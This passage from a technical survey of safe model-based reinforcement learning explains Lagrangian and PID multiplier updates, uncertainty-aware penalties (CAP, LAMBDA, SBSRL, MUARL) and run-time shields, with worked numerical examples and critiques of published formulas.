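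Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, note that finding the best solution overall is computationally hard when the policy is a neural network, so they aim for one that is best among similar policies and multipliers. Their printed update for the multiplier has a minus sign in place of the plus, which would weaken the penalty whenever cost was too high. Their own derivation gives a plus, as does OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe-learning algorithms.

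### Delay and oscillation

The delivery robot's shortcut adds 1 unit of reward but has a 10 per cent chance of a collision. Its owner accepts up to 0.05 collisions per trip on average. If the robot takes the shortcut on a fraction p of its trips, then L = p − λ(0.1p − 0.05). The solution is p = 0.5 and λ = 10, where the expected penalty for taking the shortcut equals the reward it adds.

Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 1, and the robot makes 100 trips between updates. It soon takes the shortcut every time, at a cost of 0.1 per trip, so each update raises λ by 0.05. λ reaches 10 after 200 updates, but by then the robot has made 20,000 trips and had about 2,000 collisions, twice as many as the owner accepts. λ responds only to cost that has already occurred. SafePO, another library, also updates λ once per training round, using the cost of that round's episodes, according to its documentation page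 *Lagrangian Methods*.

Next, λ overshoots because the policy changes gradually. The robot is still taking too many shortcuts when λ passes 10, so λ keeps rising until cost has fallen to 0.05. The robot is now exactly at the limit, but λ is well above 10, so the robot keeps giving up shortcuts. It starts taking more of them again only when λ has dropped below 10, and the cycle repeats.

In this cycle, λ peaks a quarter of a period after cost does. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed the same lag in a Safety Gym task with the four-legged Doggo robot. In most of the Safety Gym environments they tried, cost either oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly. Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods do not rule this out. Stooke and colleagues point out that the proofs require λ to change more slowly than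 the policy, which allows many policies to break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

According to OmniSafe's documentation, a high learning rate or starting value for the multiplier λ can lead to low reward, while low values can lead to constraint violations.

More recently, *How Does The Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traced the instability to the Lagrangian's non-convex shape, meaning roughly that it has many separate peaks and valleys. That shape may well worsen the instability with neural networks, but it can't be the only cause, because the delivery robot still oscillates even though its Lagrangian has no such peaks or valleys.

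### The augmented Lagrangian

One remedy is to add a quadratic term, so that the penalty grows faster the further cost is above the limit. SafeDreamer uses this method to train its policy. With Δ = C − b, the penalty Ψ and the new multiplier are

Ψ = λΔ + (μ/2)Δ² and λ ← λ + μΔ, if λ + μΔ ≥ 0

Ψ = −λ²/(2μ) and λ ← 0, otherwise

Here μ is both the weight of the quadratic term and the learning rate of λ. In the first case, Ψ rises with cost at a rate of λ + μΔ, which is the new value of λ. The current policy update therefore already uses the increased weight on cost, whereas the plain method would apply it only in the next update. Applying it earlier dampens the oscillation.

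The table shows three updates with SafeDreamer's starting value of λ = 0.01, its limit of b = 2, and μ = 1.

| Update | Cost C | Excess Δ | λ before | Penalty Ψ | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 + 4.5 = 4.53 | 3.01 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.01 | 3.01 + 0.5 = 3.51 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 4.01 | −6.02 + 1.13 = −4.89 | 2.51 |

Although cost falls between the first two updates, λ keeps rising because cost is still above the limit. If cost then stayed at 0, λ would drop to 0.51 and then to 0. Ψ would then no longer depend on cost, so the policy would train for reward alone until cost exceeded the limit again.

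In many versions of the method, μ starts small and grows. SafeDreamer's published rule is μ ← max(μ(1 + ν), 1), with ν apparently equal to 5 × 10⁻⁹. The first update raises μ to 1 if it starts lower, and after that μ would be effectively constant, growing by only about 0.5 per cent in a million updates.

### SafeDreamer's trained policy

Huang and colleagues call this version of SafeDreamer BSRP-Lag, for background safety-reward planning with a Lagrangian. "Background" means that the imagining happens during training, not while the robot is choosing an action. Each update has five steps:

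1. The world model encodes 64 stored sequences of 16 steps each, which gives 1,024 model states.
2. From each of these states, the policy acts inside the world model for 15 steps. The total of 15,360 imagined steps is about a third of what the planner uses for one decision.
3. The reward and cost predictors and the two critics supply the TD(λ) returns, written here as R̂ for reward and Ĉ for cost.
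4. The policy changes so as to raise R̂ and lower the penalty on Ĉ. It also receives a small bonus for entropy, the randomness of its choices, which keeps it exploring.
5. The multiplier changes according to the same Ĉ.

Between updates, the policy acts in the real environment, and the results go into the store.

From the Lagrangian, the objective in step 4 should be to maximise

Σ [R̂(sₜ) + η · entropy] − Ψ(Ĉ, λ, μ)

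where η is the weight of the entropy bonus. The published formula is a loss, which training minimises, so every sign should be reversed. As printed, only the sign of the reward is. A program that minimised this loss would seek reward, but it would also make the policy less random and drive cost up. The likeliest explanation is a missing pair of brackets, because cost fell during training in the reported experiments.

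The printed loss also puts both returns inside the stop-gradient operator. Taken literally, this would treat them as constants, so the policy could not learn from either. An earlier version of the paper by Huang and colleagues describes the operator as applying to the world model and the critics, which makes sense because updating the policy should not change the networks used to evaluate it.

The limit b applies to a whole episode, while Ĉ estimates discounted future cost from a single state. Huang and colleagues compared b with the sum of the cost returns over the imagined steps, because this brought the policy closer to zero cost than using their average did. The sum is a much stricter test. Suppose a policy incurs a steady cost of c per decision. At γ = 0.997, each return is about 333c, so the average stays within a limit of 2 if c is at most 0.006, or 1.5 per episode of 250 decisions,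 which is close to the nominal limit. The sum over 15 steps is about 5,000c, which allows only 0.1 per episode. Much of the policy's caution may therefore come from using the sum and not from the limit of 2 itself.

BSRP-Lag also worked with a limit of 0 on some tasks, but it needed more data. At this limit, λ can fall only if the predicted cost is negative, so each time the cost model predicts a cost that would not occur, the penalty increases permanently.

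### Whether to trust imagined cost

BSRP-Lag adjusts λ according to imagined cost, so it can correct a policy before the next real episode. But the cost model learns to predict cost from earlier violations, so some real violations must happen first. If the model underestimates the danger, λ may fall while the robot keeps hitting things.

Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) note in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* that checking a cost limit requires accurate estimates, but a model's errors accumulate. On simulated walking robots, their method matched the performance of model-free methods with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and met the constraints about equally well.

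Jayant and Bhatnagar's method, MBPPO-Lag, is PPO-Lagrangian trained on imagined trajectories. At each step, a network chosen at random from an ensemble predicts the next state. The policy keeps training on these trajectories as long as enough of the networks predict that it is still improving. The agent then collects new real data and retrains the ensemble.

The imagined trajectories are shorter than a real episode, so their total cost is too low to compare with the full limit. Jayant and Bhatnagar found that dividing the limit by ten for trajectories a tenth as long still led to violations, which they attribute to errors in the model. They therefore multiply the limit by a factor β that the designer has to tune. A smaller β reduces cost, but one that is too small also reduces reward.

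On two Safety Gym navigation tasks with extra hazards, MBPPO-Lag reached the same reward as PPO-Lagrangian with a quarter to a third of the real experience and about 60 per cent fewer violations. Violations fell by less than the number of real steps did, so MBPPO-Lag probably had somewhat more violations per step. The model reduced total violations by shortening training, and there is no sign that it made each step safer. Jayant and Bhatnagar warn that cautious exploration produces less varied data, which makes the model harder to learn, especially for complex robots such as Doggo.

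*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) presents Safe SLAC, which makes much less use of its world model. The model compresses camera images into a latent state and learns to predict the next image, reward and cost, but it never generates imagined trajectories for training. The policy and critics learn from stored real steps, with the latent state as their input. The model mainly provides a compact summary of what the robot has seen, including information relevant to cost.

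Hogewind and colleagues first tried to adjust λ using the cost critic's estimates. The critic was so biased that the agent could not learn a safe policy, and known remedies for such bias did not help. A biased critic distorts both the policy's estimates of which actions are dangerous and the weight λ places on danger. They then adjusted λ using the real cost of each training episode, which worked if λ changed slowly enough. But with the Doggo robot, the default learning rate for λ left cost slightly above the limit of 25. Tripling that rate made the robot safer but reduced its reward.

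| Method | Experience that trains the policy | Cost that adjusts λ | What chooses real actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe SLAC | Real steps | Real | Trained policy |
| MBPPO-Lag | Mostly imagined steps | Mostly imagined, with a reduced limit | Trained policy |
| BSRP-Lag | Imagined steps | Imagined | Trained policy |
| OSRP-Lag | Imagined steps, for reward only | Real | Planner |

BSRP-Lag relies on the kind of estimate that failed in Safe SLAC. Safe SLAC's critic learned from one real step at a time, while SafeDreamer's returns include up to 15 steps of predicted cost and so depend less on the critic. This difference may explain why the same kind of estimate worked in SafeDreamer but not in Safe SLAC, though no experiment has isolated its effect.

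### PID control

Stooke and colleagues treat λ as a control problem, like keeping a room at a set temperature. The plain update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and integral control on its own tends to oscillate. Their method adds two terms to make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · D)

- Δ is the amount by which the latest cost exceeds the limit. This proportional term reacts immediately and disappears as soon as cost is back at the limit.
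- I is the running total of Δ, which the algorithm never lets fall below 0. It removes small violations that would otherwise persist.
- D is the rise in cost since the last update, or 0 if cost has fallen. It can raise λ while cost is still below the limit.

The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. With K_P and K_D at 0, the method reduces to the plain Lagrangian.

In the Safety Gym tests, adding the proportional term to PPO-Lagrangian damped most of the oscillation and kept returns high over a wide range of the integral gain K_I. A very large K_I also stopped the oscillation, but the multiplier λ then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term prevented cost from overshooting the limit on a task where the Doggo robot had to press buttons.

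*Saute RL* (2022), by contrast, reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On one task with the Car robot, the PID version had an average cost of 13.7 during training, but one episode in ten had a cost of about 48 or more, and one in a hundred about 83 or more. A steadier λ controls the average cost better but does not prevent individual high-cost episodes.

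PID control also can't prevent the first accident, because an agent that has never incurred any cost has a λ of 0, and even the derivative term does nothing until cost begins to rise.

### PID control in the planner

In OSRP-Lag, SafeDreamer's planner ranks the accepted plans by R̂ − λĈ, the predicted return minus λ times the predicted cost. After each real episode, a PID controller recalculates λ from the episode's cost.

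The published gains are K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.01, and λ is capped at 0.1. Once an episode's cost exceeds the limit by 1, the proportional term alone raises λ to the cap. With a limit of 2, episodes with costs of 3 and 50 therefore produce the same λ. The controller acts almost like a switch and provides little of the graded response that PID control is meant to give.

The cap also keeps the penalty small. At λ = 0.1, a plan with 1 more unit of predicted cost than another needs only 0.1 more reward to rank equally, so most of the protection probably comes from rejecting plans. How much 0.1 matters depends on the task. Stooke and colleagues note that if all rewards become ten times larger, λ must increase tenfold to have the same effect, and a fixed cap would prevent that increase. Huang and colleagues recommend tuning the controller's starting value and gains for other tasks.

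Huang and colleagues cite Stooke and colleagues as the source of the integral term in SafeDreamer's appendix, but the appendix adds D to the total where the original adds Δ. As printed, the total therefore grows whenever the cost rises, whether or not the cost exceeds the limit, and it can never fall.

Suppose the limit is 2 and every episode has a cost of 10. The original total grows by 8 each episode, while the printed total stops growing after the first. If cost instead alternates between 0 and 1, the limit is never exceeded and the original λ stays at 0. The printed total grows by 1 every other episode, and after about 60 episodes it keeps λ at the cap permanently. Training lasts about 2,000 episodes, so a program that followed the appendix would spend most of them with a fixed penalty of 0.1. The error may be only in the printed algorithm.

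Huang and colleagues' code comes with instructions for testing a finished OSRP-Lag agent, which set the starting penalty to 0.1, the same value as the cap.

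## Allowing for the model's own uncertainty

A Lagrange multiplier based on real cost can correct for a model's errors only after the robot has had some collisions. A more cautious agent estimates in advance how wrong its model might be and leaves a safety margin.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. If a gremlin ahead of the robot turns left or right at random, no amount of data will let the robot predict its next turn. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data. A robot that has never braked on a particular floor can't predict its braking distance there, but it could learn this from a few trials.

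*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a particularly successful way to distinguish randomness in the world from a lack of data. Several networks train on different random resamples of the same data, and each predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. The variance represents the randomness, and disagreement between the networks represents the lack of data.

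For example, five networks predict how far the robot rolls after braking. On the familiar floor, they all predict 40 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm. On the new floor, they predict 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 cm, each with the same standard deviation as before. The total variance on the new floor is 300 cm², of which 100 comes from each network's own variance and 200 from the spread of their means. More braking trials would reduce the spread of the means but not each network's own variance.

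Many methods, including MBPPO-Lag, pick one of the networks at random for each imagined step. The robot then seems to roll about 30 cm one time and 70 cm the next, as if the floor varied that much. Frauenknecht and colleagues use a simple random walk to show that picking networks this way makes the environment seem more random than it is.

There are several alternatives to an ensemble:

- A Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over the model's weights and updates it with the data. The result, the posterior, is impossible to calculate exactly for a large network. One approximation, SWAG, fits a normal distribution to the weights that the network passes through during training. Each draw from it gives a slightly different model.
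- A Gaussian process is a distribution over whole functions, with a standard deviation that shrinks near the data. It suits small problems and comes with better theory.
- An evidential network predicts a distribution over possible means and variances in a single pass. The distribution should be wide where the training data offer little evidence.

All of these are stand-ins for the difference between the model and the world, which an agent can't measure in places it has not visited.

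### From one-step errors to total cost

Conservative and adaptive penalty (CAP), the method of Ma and colleagues, relies on a lemma about how the model's one-step prediction errors add up. Let P(s, a) be the true probabilities of the next state after taking action a in state s, and let P̂(s, a) be the model's estimates of them. Let C(π) be the true discounted cost of policy π, and Ĉ(π) its discounted cost inside the model. The lemma bounds how far C(π) can exceed Ĉ(π).

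1. Imagine an episode in which the model generates the first j steps and the real world generates the rest. Call its expected cost Wⱼ. Then W₀ = C(π), and Wⱼ approaches Ĉ(π) as j grows.
2. Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ only in what generates the step after sⱼ. From then on, both episodes continue in the real world, where the expected future cost is V. Therefore Wⱼ − Wⱼ₊₁ = γʲ⁺¹ · E[V(s′) under P − V(s′) under P̂], averaged over the states and actions that the policy reaches after j steps in the model.
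3. If each cost is between 0 and 1, V is between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). If P and P̂ are at most ε apart in total variation, the two averages of V differ by at most ε/(1 − γ).
4. Adding up the differences for all j gives

C(π) − Ĉ(π) ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9, out of a possible 100. A policy with a predicted cost of 5 could therefore have a true cost of up to 14.9, even though the model's probability for any next event is off by at most 0.1 percentage points.

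Total variation here means half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Some texts use the full sum, which would make the same error 0.002 and require an extra factor of ½ in the formula. Ma and colleagues' definition of distance gives the full sum, but their proof uses half of it, which is enough when costs can't be negative.

How loose the bound is depends on the kind of error in the model. If the model omits a 1-in-1,000 chance per step that the robot gets permanently stuck in a hazard zone, at a cost of 1 per step, the true cost is about 9.0 higher than predicted, which is close to the bound. If the omitted event is a single collision after which the robot carries on as before, the true cost is only about 0.1 higher. The lemma must cover the worse case because it places no restriction on what follows an error.

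### CAP's guarantee and the data it needs

Step 2 averages over states that the model visits, so a planner can evaluate the bound without the real environment. CAP does this by inflating the cost of every imagined step:

c(s, a) + γβ · u(s, a)

Here β is the highest possible future cost (1/(1 − γ) in the example), and u(s, a) is an upper limit on the one-step error. If a policy's inflated cost in the model is at most b, its true cost is also at most b.

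The difficulty is finding such a u. For problems with a finite number of states |S| and actions |A|, Ma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to set

u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8n) · ln(4|S||A| / δ) )

where n is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. To cover every policy during K rounds of training, the 4 inside the logarithm becomes 4K.

Their test used an 8 × 8 grid, which has 64 states, and four actions. With δ = 0.05, getting u down to 0.1 takes

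n = 64 × ln(20,480) / (8 × 0.1²) ≈ 7,900

visits to each of the 256 state-action pairs, or about two million samples in all. The test collected 15,000. Spread evenly, that is 59 visits per pair and a u of 1.16, although total variation can never exceed 1.

Even a u of 0.1 would be of little use, because at γ = 0.99 it adds 9.9 to the cost of every step, while an actual violation costs only 1. To reduce the addition to 0.1 per step, the agent would need to visit every state-action pair about 78 million times.

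Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty is so cautious that there may be no policy that meets the limit. The algorithm they tested therefore uses κ/√n, which has the same shape but an adjustable scale κ. The theorem corresponds to a κ of about 8.9, while the fixed values they tried in the gridworld were between 0 and 0.1. After each round, CAP adjusts κ according to the real cost:

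κ ← max(0, κ + α(real cost − b))

Like the plain update of a Lagrange multiplier, this adjustment of κ reacts only after a real violation. κ also falls whenever the real cost is below the limit, even if the model is still poor. The theorem no longer applies, because nothing ensures that the penalty exceeds the model's error.

### CAP in tests

The gridworlds had random rewards and costs, and one move in five slipped in a random direction. Each of 30 training rounds produced a new policy. Ma and colleagues report that, across 100 gridworlds, CAP never produced a policy that broke the limit, while planning without a penalty produced about ten such policies per gridworld. CAP's return was 0.494, almost the same as the 0.50 achieved without a penalty. Every fixed κ gave a lower return and more violations than CAP, probably because the best κ varied between gridworlds.

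In the first round, CAP's average return was higher than that of the best policy within the limit, which does not fit the count of zero. Ma and colleagues say this is because CAP may break the limit at the start, so the count presumably leaves out that round.

They also tested CAP with a constrained cross-entropy planner on two harder tasks. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot must run at less than half the speed of an unconstrained expert. In Car-Racing, which the agent sees as images from above, any skid counts as a violation and the cost limit is 0. In the table, violations are the number of training episodes that broke the limit, out of 100 for HalfCheetah and 200 for Car-Racing.

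| Scale κ | HalfCheetah: return | cost (limit 152) | violations | Car-Racing: return | cost (limit 0) | violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |

The adaptive scale gave the best compromise between reward and safety, but a fixed κ of 1 had fewer violations on both tasks while earning less reward. In Car-Racing the adaptive κ can't fall, because the real cost is never below the limit of 0, but almost half of the training episodes still included a skid.

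PPO-Lagrangian needed a million steps to match CAP's return on HalfCheetah, ten times as many as CAP, and exceeded the limit in 108 of 1,000 episodes. In Car-Racing, PPO-Lagrangian learned to keep the car stationary.

CAP's penalty on HalfCheetah may not measure epistemic uncertainty. It is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, which is usually interpreted as randomness in the world. It can therefore discourage an action with variable results even where data are plentiful. For Car-Racing, Ma and colleagues used the disagreement between five networks that each predict the next latent state, which is closer to what the lemma requires.

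### The worst of five models

An agent can also avoid setting a penalty altogether. Pessimism about cost, which Liu and colleagues' planner applied to single plans, means judging a policy by the highest cost that any plausible model predicts for it. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, combine this with optimism about reward in an agent called LAMBDA. It learns from camera images with a recurrent world model and trains its policy as follows:

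1. Draw five sets of model weights from a SWAG posterior.
2. Let the policy act for 15 steps in each of the five models, from the same starting state.
3. Estimate the reward return and the cost return in each model, with the help of critics.
4. Keep the highest reward return and the highest cost return, which may come from different models.
5. Update the policy with an augmented Lagrangian, the method SafeDreamer later used.

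Suppose the five models predict rewards of 6, 7, 9, 5 and 8 for a turn past a pillar, and costs of 0.1, 0, 0.2, 3 and 0.1. LAMBDA uses the highest prediction of each, a reward of 9 and a cost of 3, so the turn exceeds a cost limit of 1 even though the average predicted cost is only 0.68. Using the highest reward is meant to encourage exploration of unfamiliar behaviour, as long as none of the five models predicts too much cost.

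A sample of five models can easily miss a danger. If a tenth of all plausible models predict a collision, the chance that none of the five does is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. LAMBDA draws new models for every update, so the danger will affect some updates but not most.

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 25, equivalent to a cost rate of 0.025.

| Task | Return | Episode cost | Cost rate |
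|---|---|---|---|
| Point, easier goal task | 18.8 | 11.2 | 0.034 |
| Point, harder goal task | 13.3 | 9.1 | 0.043 |
| Car, easier goal task | 16.7 | 23.1 | 0.036 |
| Point, button task | 5.4 | 21.7 | 0.038 |
| Point, box-pushing task | 0.3 | 21.4 | 0.017 |
| Doggo, easier goal task | 5.9 | 11.4 | 0.046 |

LAMBDA's final policies met the limit on all six tasks, while CPO's met it on none. LAMBDA failed to learn to push the box because the box hid the goal from the camera, but it succeeded when As and colleagues made the box partly transparent.

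On five of the six tasks, however, LAMBDA's cost rate was above 0.025, so the average training episode broke the limit. Its cost rate averaged 47% of unconstrained PPO's, compared with 41% for PPO-Lagrangian. LAMBDA still took far fewer unsafe steps in total, because it trained for one or two million steps and PPO-Lagrangian for at least ten million. The paper by As and colleagues leaves safety during learning as an open problem.

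The evidence for pessimism itself is weaker. Yarden As and colleagues compared LAMBDA with a version that averages over the five models. LAMBDA's policies were generally safer and earned more reward, and the averaging version failed on the button task. But that version treats both reward and cost differently from LAMBDA, so the comparison can't show which change made the difference.

### Requiring every sampled model to be safe

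In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee, As and colleagues (2026) describe earlier ways of finding the worst case as heuristics that give up the theoretical guarantees. Their method, SBSRL, draws a fixed number of models and requires the policy's cost in each one to stay below the limit by a safety margin.

This can be less strict than LAMBDA's rule, which picks the worst model separately for each starting state. Suppose model A predicts a cost of 2 from the left side of the room and 0 from the right, while model B predicts the reverse. If both sides are equally likely, the policy's average cost is 1 in either model. LAMBDA's rule would give an average of 2, because it uses model A for the left side and model B for the right.

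The theory behind SBSRL requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the real environment, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The simulated tests used 30 samples. In the earlier example, where a tenth of plausible models predict a collision, 30 samples would include none of those models only 4 per cent of the time.

Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL with Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every training episode, while a version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it on both tasks. Both tasks are small, but this is cleaner evidence for pessimism about cost than LAMBDA's comparison, because the two versions differ only in how they treat cost.

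SBSRL with an ensemble was also tested on a remote-controlled car that had to drive around a pile of tyres. After initial training on recorded trajectories, the car earned more reward with practice and stayed safe throughout three runs. When the policy only had to keep the ensemble's average cost estimate within the limit, the car had more costly collisions.

Any such method depends on drawing its models from the right distribution. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) presents a planner that uses a set of samples to represent uncertainty about a model's unknown parameters. The planner's probabilistic guarantee holds only if the samples come from the true distribution. If the samples represent that distribution poorly, the planner may be slightly too cautious or occasionally violate a constraint.

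### A separate limit on uncertainty

CAP adds an uncertainty term to the predicted cost, so a plan with no predicted cost can have an uncertainty term as large as the entire limit. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* treats the two separately. Its method, MUARL, builds on TD-MPC2, a model-based agent that plans in a learned latent space, and replaces the dynamics model with an evidential network. One pass through this network gives both kinds of uncertainty, which avoids running an ensemble for every candidate plan.

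MUARL's planner samples many plans and averages them, giving more weight to those that score well. It has one constraint on predicted cost and another on model uncertainty, each with its own Lagrange multiplier. A plan through an unfamiliar area scores lower even if its predicted cost is 0. But the multipliers only lower a plan's score, so a plan with enough reward could still get a high weight despite breaking a constraint.

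In a navigation task with a simulated car, the evidential network recognised unfamiliar situations markedly better than an ensemble or a normalising flow, another kind of probabilistic network. On Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, versions of MUARL met the constraints more often and had lower total cost than model-free and other model-based methods, and their reward was competitive.

Frauenknecht and colleagues developed Infoprop, which ends an imagined trajectory when either the uncertainty of a single step or the accumulated uncertainty exceeds its own threshold. The second threshold stops trajectories in which every step looks reliable but small errors have added up. For safety, they also count leaving the region where the model is reliable as a failure in itself.

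### Too much caution

A safety margin for model uncertainty can prevent an agent from collecting the data it needs to reduce that margin. A robot that avoids an unfamiliar corridor collects no data there, so its predictions about the corridor remain uncertain and it continues to avoid it. When κ, the weight on CAP's uncertainty penalty, was fixed at 10, the HalfCheetah agent ended up with a lower return than an agent acting at random.

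LAMBDA's optimism about reward and the fall in CAP's κ after safe episodes both counteract this. SBSRL addresses the problem directly by requiring the policy to visit states whose uncertainty adds up to at least a set amount, while staying within the cost limit in all sampled models. The requirement has no effect if the most rewarding policy already meets it. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than ActSafe, an earlier method that spends its first few episodes only on exploration.

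A more basic objection to penalising uncertainty is that unfamiliar states are not necessarily dangerous. A robot may have driven past a pillar many times, so its model predicts very well near the pillar, but never have crossed the open floor on the other side of the room. A penalty on uncertainty then pushes the robot toward the pillar.

*Learning from World Feedback* reports that adding uncertainty penalties to a planner raised its collision rate from 26 to 34 per cent. The correlation between model uncertainty and actual risk was below 0.15. Using a direct measure of danger instead, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, the time to collision or a predictor trained on past collisions, reduced the rate to between 1 and 14 per cent with the same world model and planner.

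This is consistent with the cost simulation lemma, because an upper bound can be correct and still rank plans badly. The looser the bound, the more the ranking depends on uncertainty instead of predicted cost. The result is a good reason to improve the cost estimate before adding a large margin to it, at least when sensors can measure the danger directly.

### Models that agree and are wrong

The opposite failure, in which the networks agree on a wrong prediction, is more dangerous. The networks in an ensemble usually share a design and a training method, and their data come from the same experience. If the robot has only ever driven on dry floors, all five networks may predict the same braking distance on a wet one. They also cannot disagree about an obstacle missing from the model state, like the block that the world model of Mootz and colleagues failed to retain.

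In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in recurrent world models like SafeDreamer's. They trained the models on four simulated control tasks and added an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state. They then generated 50-step imagined trajectories from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, and ran the same actions in the simulator to find the true positions of the robot's body.

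The error in the predicted positions grew along the trajectories, but the ensemble's disagreement did not. Disagreement stayed low when trajectories started from familiar states, and when they started from unfamiliar states, it began high but quickly fell to the same low level. Berger and colleagues found signs that the imagined trajectories drift toward parts of the latent space that are common in the training data. Each further step is then easy to predict, but the imagined robot is no longer where the real one would be.

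The lemma can account for such a drift in principle, because the step at which the model leaves the true path is a large one-step error, which the lemma multiplies by the highest possible future cost. But a penalty that adds up disagreement and scales it by a small tuned weight may count only a brief rise in uncertainty, because the many steps that follow look reliable.

The models also consistently overestimated reward. Berger and colleagues link this to the same drift, since well-trained agents collect most of their data while performing well. They did not test cost predictions. If a fairly safe policy has collected most of the data, imagined trajectories might drift toward safe behaviour in the same way, and all five networks could predict no cost for a dangerous plan. SafeDreamer imagines only 15 steps at a time, so its trajectories have less time to drift, but its critics learn from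 those trajectories.

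## Checking and overriding actions at run time

An agent can also check each action just before carrying it out. A task policy proposes an action, a predictor estimates whether a violation will follow, and a backup action replaces the proposed one if the risk is too high. Engineers call this a shield or a safety filter. The filter needs only the proposed action from the task policy, so any controller can serve as the task policy, including a person with a remote control.

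### From one corrected step to a planned way back

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal and colleagues added a correction layer to the end of a policy network. Let q(s) be a measure of danger, such as closeness to the nearest wall, that must not exceed a limit d. A network learns how strongly each control changes this measure, which gives the prediction

q(s′) ≈ q(s) + g(s) · a

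The layer then replaces the proposed action a with the nearest action that meets the limit:

a − k · g(s), where k = max(0, [q(s) + g(s) · a − d] / [g(s) · g(s)])

Suppose q is 0.7, the limit is 0.9, and g is 0.5 for driving and 0.1 for turning. The policy proposes driving at 0.8 without turning. The predicted danger is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, which is 0.2 over the limit, so k is 0.2 / 0.26 ≈ 0.77. The corrected action is to drive at 0.42 and turn by −0.08, which lowers the predicted danger to the limit of 0.9.

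Computing the correction takes almost no time, provided that only one limit matters at once. But the layer checks only one step ahead. By the time it corrects a fast robot, it may already be too late to avoid a violation, and the formula may then give a braking command stronger than the motors can deliver.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2021) requires a planned way back to safety. Before each action, the filter searches for a plan of N actions that

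- starts as close as possible to the proposed action
- breaks no constraint in any predicted state
- ends in a region known to be safe, such as standing still away from obstacles.

The robot carries out the first action of the plan. If the next search fails, it follows the rest of the previous plan, so it always has a route to safety as long as the model is right. (Proofs for learned dynamics also need a bound on the model's error.)

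A short horizon makes this filter more cautious, but it makes SafeDreamer's planner brake too late. The robot in the earlier example needs 40 decisions to brake from full speed. With a horizon of 15 steps, the filter would limit it to little more than a third of that speed, because no 15-step plan could bring it to a standstill from any higher speed.

### Estimating the risk from imagined trajectories

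Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield on DreamerV3. Approximate model-based shielding (AMBS) handles each decision as follows:

1. The task policy, which has learned to maximise reward, proposes an action.
2. The world model generates 512 imagined trajectories of 15 steps. Each starts with the proposed action and continues with the task policy.
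3. For each trajectory, the shield adds up the discounted predicted costs. For the last state it uses the lower of two critics' estimates of the cost still to come, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps.
4. A violation costs 10, so even one at step 30 would bring the total to 0.997²⁹ × 10 ≈ 9.2. A trajectory counts as safe if its total is below this.
5. The action goes ahead if the safe share is at least 1 − Δ + ε, where Δ = 0.1 is the accepted risk and ε = 0.09 is an allowance for error. Otherwise a backup policy acts, which has learned to minimise cost and ignores reward.

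The required share is therefore 99 per cent, and six unsafe trajectories out of 512 are enough to trigger an override.

Step 4 can miss a possible violation that the cost model is unsure about. If the model gives a state a 40 per cent chance of being a violation, it predicts an average cost of 4, so the trajectory stays below the threshold and counts as fully safe.

The accepted risk also applies only to the next 30 steps. A robot that ran a 10 per cent risk in each of 33 successive windows, about a thousand steps in total, would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one violation.

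### What 738 trajectories establish

The estimated share comes from a random sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent samples, it lies within ε of the model's true share with confidence 1 − δ if the number of trajectories m satisfies

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, this gives ln 40 / 0.005 ≈ 738 trajectories, regardless of how complicated the robot or the room is. The confidence applies to each decision separately, so over 1,000 decisions, up to 50 estimates could be expected to be off by more than 0.05.

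The bound covers only sampling error. Suppose the world model has lost track of a block, as happened in the maze of Mootz and colleagues, and predicts that a push never causes a collision. All 738 simulated trajectories are then safe and the model's collision probability is below 5 per cent, but the real ball still hits the block. Simulating more trajectories would only estimate the same wrong probability more precisely.

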